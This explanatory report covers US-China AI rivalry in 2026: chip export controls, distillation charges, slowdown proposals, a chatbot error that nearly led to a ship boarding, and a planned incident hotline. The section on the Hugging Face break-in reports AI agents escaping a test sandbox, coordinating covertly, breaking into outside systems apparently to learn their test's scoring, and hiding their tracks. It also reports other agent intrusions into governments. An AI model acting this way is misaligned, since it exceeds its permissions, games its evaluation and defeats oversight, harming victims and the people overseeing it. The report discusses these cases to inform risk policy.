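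The history shows that fear of China was useful to many companies, but companies can also profit from a real danger. Transformer's article acknowledges that some of the people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say. Its writers were not wholly detached either. One is Transformer's editor, and the publication's main funder also supported two research centres that the article credits with shaping chip policy. The article discloses the funding, and readers can check many of the public statements it quotes. It therefore offers stronger evidence about how companies argued than about what China intends.

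### When company leaders were closer to the truth

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Their predictions for the next six months generally came true within six to 18 months. If they were exaggerating to win money and influence, their predictions should have been far too optimistic. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious.

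In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Schmidt, whose commission had argued for more spending on AI, was among the few people who had predicted such progress. When he made the forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

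Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey with a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, respondents expected 60% and AI scored 72.6%. In cybersecurity, they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Todd also notes that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

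Company leaders had an advantage because they knew about models that outsiders had not seen. Their record is a good reason to take seriously their predictions about how fast their own technology will improve. It is a much weaker reason to trust their judgement of Chinese companies, about which they have no such inside knowledge, and no reason to trust their views on the aims of Chinese leaders. Todd's scoring therefore weakens one common reason for dismissing the companies, but it does not confirm the race they describe.

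### Is this another missile gap?

Critics of the AI race can cite the missile gap of the late 1950s as a precedent. Then, too, alarming estimates helped companies that hoped to sell a solution, and secrecy made the estimates hard to disprove. However, the missile forecasts overstated Soviet strength, while most public estimates of AI in 2026 put the United States ahead, and people disagreed about how long its lead would last.

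Analysts can also test some of a rival's AI models directly, which American analysts could not do with Soviet missiles in 1960. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight Chinese model and measure what it does. Other parts of the competition are harder to observe than missiles were. Satellite photographs taken in 1961 resolved much of the missile dispute because launch sites were large and few, but a photograph of a data centre would not show whether the centre was being used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise.

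Most American analysts in the late 1950s assumed that because the Soviet Union could build hundreds of long-range missiles, it would. Someone who sees China's engineers, power stations and chip factories and concludes that its government must be racing to AGI may be making the same mistake of inferring intentions from capabilities.

Anyone who remembers only the false alarm could make the opposite mistake and underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union later built more missiles than American officials expected, and most forecasters of AI progress have recently been too cautious. China could also decide to pursue AGI quickly after years of concentrating on adoption. Its existing models, chips and engineers would shorten the time it needed, and outsiders might miss the first steps because companies could take them in unreleased work.

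## Chip controls, copying charges and calls to slow down

A government that cannot tell whether a rival is racing for AGI can hedge by making AGI harder for the rival to build. Since 2022 the United States has limited the advanced chips that China can buy, and in 2026 it accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a huge scale. American officials call these moves defensive, but Chinese officials call them an attempt to keep China behind, and they saw the same aim in an American company leader's plea to slow AI down.

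### Closing one gap after another

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, issued two rules on chips and supercomputers. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, their purpose was to keep China from using this technology to modernise its armed forces. The Cairo Review describes a broader aim of slowing China's progress in AI while American companies pushed ahead. American officials then kept finding gaps and writing new rules.

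| Date | American measure | Gap officials wanted to close | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Military use of advanced computing | Tightened in 2023 |
| October 2023 | New measure of chip performance; wider licensing | Chips just under the old limits; shipments through third countries | Further rules followed |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Chinese access to chips in other countries | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
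| April 2025 | Ban on selling China Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet earlier rules | Use of permitted chips to run AI models | Reversed that summer |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | Suspended for a year in November 2025 |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Renting chips in foreign data centres | Open for comment until January 2027 |

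Under the rule of 16 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to large amounts of computing power. The threshold is the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that someone will divert them.

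BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control such access. Chinese officials therefore had some reason to see the rule as a new restriction, even though American officials saw it as a fix to an old one.

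China's commerce ministry said the next day that the United States had stretched the idea of national security and interfered in trade between Chinese companies and other countries. Its statement, in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), also threatened countermeasures. The foreign ministry accused Washington of using export controls to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

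The terms of the rule give some support to both sides. It covers every company headquartered in China, whether or not the company works for the armed forces, which fits an aim of holding back Chinese AI in general. But it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, so it does not look like an attempt to damage Chinese business as a whole.

The Cairo Review argued in 2025 that no government would let companies with military links send sensitive data to foreign data centres, so the military case for controlling those centres was weak. That is a fair point about secret data, but a Chinese company could train a general-purpose model abroad on ordinary data and bring it home for the army to use. An official who worries about this has to treat every capable Chinese model as a possible military one. The resulting policy is hard to distinguish from one that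 simply aims to keep Chinese AI behind.

Licensing decisions will be better evidence of the rule's purpose than its text. The narrower purpose will look more credible if BIS approves Chinese companies after finding no military ties, while Beijing's reading will look more credible if BIS refuses almost all of them.

*BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule after trade talks with China. Officials would probably not have suspended the rule for a trade deal if they thought it vital to national security or were following a fixed plan to contain China.

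### China's minerals and chips

China has responded with its own restrictions. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. Beijing also cited national security and the minerals' dual use. It later suspended the ban until late November 2026. The timing suggests that China uses the ban mainly as leverage, just as the suspension of the Affiliates Rule casts doubt on the American explanation.

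The two countries are in a security dilemma over supplies. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that both want "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them" (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026)).

If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, the United States will lose its chokepoint. Chinese officials can call this effort self-defence, while American officials can see a rival escaping one of the few limits on its AI programme. Chan told Congress that the controls had accelerated the effort, so American planners should count that reaction as part of the harm a false alarm would do. If China mainly wants better factories and hospitals, the controls will have made themselves ineffective sooner, but the delay they cause may still be worthwhile if it wants military dominance.

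How China uses its scarce home-made chips could help distinguish between these possibilities. Spreading them among factories, hospitals and public services would fit its official AI plans. Concentrating them in a few huge training centres would be stronger evidence of a race to AGI, though outsiders would struggle to see what the centres were doing.

### The distillation charge

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. In April the White House repeated the charge in a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities "principally based in China". The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department then sent a cable warning of the risks of using distilled models, according to TechRadar.

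On 8 September three American agencies published a more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They were the FBI, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had made millions of requests to American models since late 2024 and extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese users, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

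The agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate. They objected to the scale and concealment, and said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. It also said that many AI companies use distillation, which is true but does not address the claim that the Chinese companies hid their identities to get access that American companies had refused them.

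The agencies' account also has flaws. They listed American models that they said DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so at least some of the dates or models appear to be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had made available for anyone to download. These problems are a reason for caution about the agencies' judgement on things that are harder to observe, such as what the Chinese government knew, though they do not clear the companies.

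OpenAI and Anthropic could settle much of the dispute about copying by letting independent experts compare the suspicious requests in their account records with the Chinese models' behaviour. Showing that the state was behind the copying would take different evidence, such as government orders, payments or the transfer of copied data to the armed forces. Most of the uses the agencies describe are commercial, including coding, legal work and customer service.

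In any case, knowledge of the copying would be weak evidence that the Chinese government directed it. By September, anyone in Beijing who followed the news knew about the accusations. If "likely" means a 75% chance that the government knew, and a government that knows about such copying directs it one time in three, the chance that the Chinese government directed it would be 25%.

The agencies recommended that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies could move suspects to weaker models without telling them. These measures may protect the companies' work, but an innocent customer who discovered them would have good reason to distrust American AI.

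### Slower, but still ahead

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

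Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises the three steps of Amodei's plan. Leading companies would give outside evaluators continuing access, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where feasible. But Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from using chips in foreign data centres. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes him as wanting democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need".

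He joined the two ideas because a larger lead allows more time for safety work. If American companies halved their rate of progress while Chinese companies kept theirs, a nine-month lead would last 18 months and a three-month lead only six. To a reader in Beijing, however, the same calculation means that the slowdown works only while China stays behind.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made this objection in an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown after the gap had widened, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's computing power.

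Xi Jinping had warned in June of a "loss of control" over AI, and in September China published a safety framework that described a "self-accelerating trend" in the technology. But Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worried Americans. He suggested that Chinese companies might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks", Mint reports. An American could easily take that remark as evidence of a race, though Xu was also acknowledging that China was behind.

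Amodei's support for slowing down is some evidence that he is sincerely worried, because a slowdown could cost Anthropic sales, although the cost stays small until one happens. The other half of his proposal, chip controls, is weaker evidence because it holds back Anthropic's competitors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made a similar point when she told Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. A Chinese reader could believe Amodei about the dangers of AI and still distrust his advice about China.

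A more reassuring proposal would specify what China would get in return. For example, the United States could offer to relax some chip controls if China accepted training limits that inspectors could check. An American government that wanted only to keep China behind would have little reason to make such an offer.

American politicians worried instead that slowing down would help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States "will lose the race to China" if it rushes AI rules into law. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China.

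Trump thought a slowdown would help China, while Beijing thought Amodei's plan would hurt China. They focused on different parts of the same proposal. Its overall effect would depend on whether chip controls slowed Chinese companies more than the voluntary limits slowed American ones, and neither government offered an estimate.

The argument that China will win if America slows down is also hard to disprove. Its supporters can cite China's progress as confirmation, and if China falls behind, they can credit American speed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Each side could then take precautions without first working out what the other intends, although the competition would continue.

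### Military and political fears

American and Chinese security officials each treat the other country's commercial AI as a possible weapon, but they emphasise different dangers. The American agencies warned that copied capabilities could improve China's military and its cyberattacks (The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*). China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten the country's political system, ideology and critical infrastructure (The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026)).

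Chen's fear has some basis in what Americans have written. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" in a January 2026 essay. Amodei may have meant this as a way to defend democracies, but a Chinese security official would reasonably take it as a threat to the Communist Party's rule.

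The military fears depend partly on how quickly armed forces can use a better model. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares AI with electricity, which changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. The article accepts that AI could spread faster, especially if it speeds up its own development. Some cyberattacks are also an exception to slow adoption, because an attacker may need only a capable model and a few skilled people.

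### How unified is the rival?

In his 1976 book, Jervis argued that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. Officials know about the quarrels and accidents behind their own policies but often see only the results of the other side's.

American accounts of the distillation charge show how this can happen. The three agencies attributed the strategy to Chinese companies and said their government was likely aware of it. But Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) blamed the country itself in its title, and CyberScoop described distillation as a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy".

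China's AI industry is made up of many separate organisations. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in the country, and the six accused companies compete with one another. The Cairo Review describes the developers of China's most advanced models as civilian companies with few or no military links. This is hard for outsiders to confirm. The Chinese government could order a civilian company to help the armed forces, though its power to do so is not evidence that it has.

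Beijing's public statements contain the same kind of error. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. The US president was publicly attacking calls for a slowdown at the time.

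Anthropic is neither fully independent of the American government nor an arm of it. It has had a Pentagon contract worth $200 million, but Amodei has also said that democracies must never use AI for mass surveillance of their own people or for propaganda. In June 2026 the Trump administration kept the company's Fable model offline for at least a week, demanding that Anthropic fix a weakness in its safeguards. The dispute shows that the two did not act as one, but also that the government had considerable power over the company. Chinese officials therefore have reason to wonder how independent American laboratories would be in a crisis.

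American policy on chips was divided too. BIS announced that the remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said a domestic scandal had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before in a controversy over an alleged Chinese spy. If Doshi is right, an analyst in Beijing would have been mistaken to look for a strategic reason for the timing.

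Chinese officials seem to understand these divisions better than their public statements suggest. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says they know splits within the administration are driving the latest restrictions, and that they need to work with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the unusually warm welcome Xi gave Trump in Shenzhen two days after BIS announced the rule. Xi would have had less reason to court Trump if he believed all of Washington was carrying out one plan. Jervis's claim therefore describes China's official language better than its diplomacy.

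### When the hostile reading was right

Misperception may explain less of this conflict than talk of defence suggests. Chinese officials who conclude that influential Americans want to limit their country's AI are right, since some have said openly that they want to keep China behind. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged AI companies to stop distillation campaigns that "threaten to close the gap" with American companies. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic urged democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up", referring to the Chinese Communist Party.

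American suspicions may also be justified. If the agencies are right about the false identities and the resellers, Chinese companies knowingly took what American companies had refused to sell them. China's mineral ban also put pressure on American industry, whatever its official purpose.

In that case, better communication would not remove the disagreement. The United States cannot keep the largest possible lead in AI and also persuade China that it is not trying to hold China back. As with the United States and Japan in the 1930s, the two sides' aims may be incompatible. The two governments might still bargain over chips, minerals and limits on dangerous AI, because each has something the other wants.

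Each side could still misjudge how hostile the other is. An American who wants China to stay behind in AI may not want to attack it, and a Chinese company that copies a coding assistant may only want to sell a cheaper one. A planner on either side would need much stronger evidence than these acts to conclude that the other is preparing for war.

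## Two incidents of 2026 and the US-China channel for AI incidents

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. In July, while OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), the agents broke into another company's computers without being told to. The target was American, but a similar break-in at a Chinese ministry could have looked like an attack. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

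### From a cargo list to a boarding party

CNN first reported the ship incident on 18 September, citing four unnamed people, and Ynetnews retells its report in detail. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components linked to a nuclear weapons programme.

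The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

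*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) and *US military AI blunder* (Hindustan Times) show how much support each part of the story has.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military was preparing to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
| The intelligence was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
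| Which chatbot the analyst used, and what the ship really carried | CNN could not find out |
| The Pentagon is rapidly spreading AI tools through the armed forces | Public announcement in January 2026 |

The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). All the details of the incident therefore come from anonymous sources. There are four of them, which makes an invented story unlikely, but they may have learned of it from the same colleagues or documents.

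Some later accounts changed the story. *Beyond the shadow war*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, blames an "automated military surveillance platform" for misidentifying a container ship. In CNN's version, a person asked the question, a person circulated the answer and other people prepared to act on it.

The claim that the incident nearly started a war is one person's judgement. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none, which showed that analysts could be wrong about a cargo without using a chatbot. That dispute ended without fighting, but an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection. Chinese officials who remembered the *Yinhe* might also have seen a second false accusation as a pretext.

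### Why the format mattered

Readers of a formal intelligence report usually assume that analysts have compared the sources and that colleagues have challenged their conclusions. In this case AI reproduced the format without that work. If the analyst had pasted the chatbot's answer into an email, a reader might have asked where it came from, but under the usual headings it looked like any other report. KGB officers misled Moscow in a similar way in 1984, when they put a British newspaper story into a top-priority cable.

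Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot flags 90% of those ships but also 1% of the innocent ones. Because innocent ships are far more common, a ship it flags has only about an 8% chance of carrying the components. If trained analysts also catch 90% of the guilty ships but wrongly flag only one innocent ship in 10,000, a ship they flag has a 90% chance. A commander who mistakes the chatbot's finding for the analysts' will therefore think the ship is about 11 times as likely to carry the components as it is.

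Even an 8% chance of a nuclear shipment would be worth investigating, since missing one could be disastrous. But the commander could first have someone check the report against the original manifest, which would be a far less drastic step than a boarding.

Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools, with no single standard for checking their output. Veteran intelligence officials said the technology was adding to the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts were more inclined to trust it. The complaint about younger analysts is common among older staff, but the pressure for speed is official policy. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a plan to make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff. Part of the reason for the hurry is fear of falling behind China, and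 that hurry may have made a mistaken confrontation with a Chinese ship more likely.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned in August that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026). If CNN's account is right, an analyst in his command had already caused trouble by trusting digital information too much.

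A note at the top saying that AI had identified the cargo would have given readers a reason to check. Such a label will become less useful as AI comes to contribute to most reports. Readers would then need to know which claims a person had checked against the original evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had relaxed their usual refusals to help with cyberattacks. The tests were supposed to run in a closed environment, but the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

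Hugging Face detected the intruder and disclosed the attack without knowing whose it was. OpenAI announced the following week that its models were responsible, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Early accounts, such as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026), said the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. METR later concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Although OpenAI could examine its own models and interview its own staff, identifying the attacker took a week, and the explanation of the motive changed within weeks.

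Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the agents "rogue", arguing that the word obscures the difference between real autonomy and a badly designed goal on a task people had assigned. Nobody ordered the break-in, but OpenAI had told its models to practise hacking and had weakened their safeguards. A foreign victim of such an attack could so accept that it was an accident and still hold the company, or the government that let it run the test, responsible.

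### The same intrusion across a border

If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated attackers operating from the United States, using stolen credentials and altering records to hide what they had done. Governments normally regard such behaviour as evidence of a planned operation, because accidents do not usually involve concealment.

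The software's country of origin would not have shown who the attacker was either. Safety rules in leading American AI systems blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so the company used a Chinese model. An investigator who found traces of that model in an American company's systems could have misidentified the attacker.

In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The company discovered the intrusion only in August and told the Australian government in September. Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called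 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain. Albanese had little reason to suspect Washington, because Australia is an American ally and OpenAI had admitted the intrusion. Officials in Beijing facing a similar intrusion would have had neither an alliance with the United States nor an admission from the company to reassure them.

The problem extends beyond American companies. In *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, the Bulgarian news site Actualno summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article by Robert Trager of Oxford University. The summary reports that agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta, China's Tencent and other companies have hacked their makers, outside firms or governments, including the US government.

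Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). He called a hotline "a step in the right direction" and cited the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, which had a direct line from 1963. But he argued that the United States and China still lacked shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

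Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Channel 4 News that the danger grows as trust falls, because people will not know whether they are seeing a faulty model or "some deliberate action". A hotline message would help, but how much would depend on when it arrived. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 60% chance that an intrusion is deliberate, and Washington responds to their complaint by saying that a company's AI agents escaped. If an innocent government would say this 90% of the time and a guilty one 60% of the time, the officials' estimate should fall only to 50%.

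Suppose Washington had sent a warning before China noticed anything, and included records of what the agents did. If an innocent government would manage this half the time and a guilty one only 5% of the time, the same 60% should fall to about 13%. The early warning is credible because a real attacker would lose its access by sending it.

In both OpenAI cases, such a warning would have been impossible at first. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models had caused it, and the Australian intrusion went undiscovered for about two months. If Beijing had asked about a similar break-in on the first day, American officials could truthfully have said that they had not ordered it. If they had also denied that it came from an American company, they would have been sincere but wrong, and the correction would have made their next denial harder to believe.

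Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents that could allow for this uncertainty. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that officials could use it to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Saying that an operation is still under investigation would not completely reassure the other side, but it is safer than guessing. Jiang also warned that one country's automatic defences might respond to suspicious activity in a way that the other took for an attack, perhaps too quickly for officials to intervene.

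### The September agreement

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, two days after CNN's report. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

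Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week. The White House announced their agreement late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of a China-US AI Dialogue |
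| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts agree on almost everything except what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". A Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the American wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean all AI. But researchers usually use "super intelligence" much more narrowly, and an official who wanted to avoid reporting a chatbot's mistake could argue that it was not an "SI incident".

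The leaders disagreed more in public. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). After the talks, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. Xi's remarks could reflect a real concern about safety, a wish to slow a competitor, or both. Trump chose the second interpretation, much as Chinese commentators had done with Amodei's essay two weeks earlier.

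CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This may matter more than the AI channel in an incident like the one with the ship. Neither a Chinese captain facing an armed boarding party nor anyone in Beijing would know that a chatbot was involved. They would need to reach American commanders quickly, whatever had caused the mistake. Experts doubt that the existing line between the two militaries would work well in such a fast-moving crisis.

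### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described their understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

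The first formulation covers every military decision, while the others cover only major ones, which could leave out small cyberattacks or the automatic defences that worried Jiang. All of them go further than the principle Xi and President Biden endorsed in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

"Involved" could also describe both an officer who studies the evidence for an hour before approving a strike and one who approves 50 recommendations in a minute. Jiang had already urged the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy (The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed a narrower rule that would be easier to interpret, under which only humans could start AI-enabled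 cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

The Shenzhen understanding would not have prevented either incident of 2026. People were involved throughout the ship incident, and the operation nearly went ahead because they trusted a false report. The break-in at Hugging Face was not a military operation. The understanding could still prevent a worse kind of accident, in which a weapon acts on such a report before anyone can check it.

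### What nobody has defined

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. China's public summary did not mention testing. By mid-November, the public statements had also left four practical questions open:

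- **What counts as an incident?** Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.
- **Who answers?** The governments had not said which officials would staff the channel, or whether they would be on duty at night.
- **Must companies report?** A government can pass on a warning only if the company that made the model tells it.
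- **What happens next?** Neither side had said what it would do after receiving an alert, such as pausing its response or sharing records.

If the threshold for reporting is too low, important warnings could get lost among trivial ones. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, and most governments would not want an urgent call about each. If the threshold is too high, a government might wait so long for proof that an intrusion was serious that the victim finds it first. A workable rule would be to report any agent that enters the other country's government or infrastructure systems without permission, even if it appears to have done no damage. That rule would cover a case like Australia's but not a company's internal mishaps.

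In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) cites the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as an example of how to staff a channel. The centers grew out of a 1987 US-Soviet agreement and keep a line open around the clock. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing also need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Through regular contact, each side would learn what an ordinary message looks like, and staff would know their counterparts.

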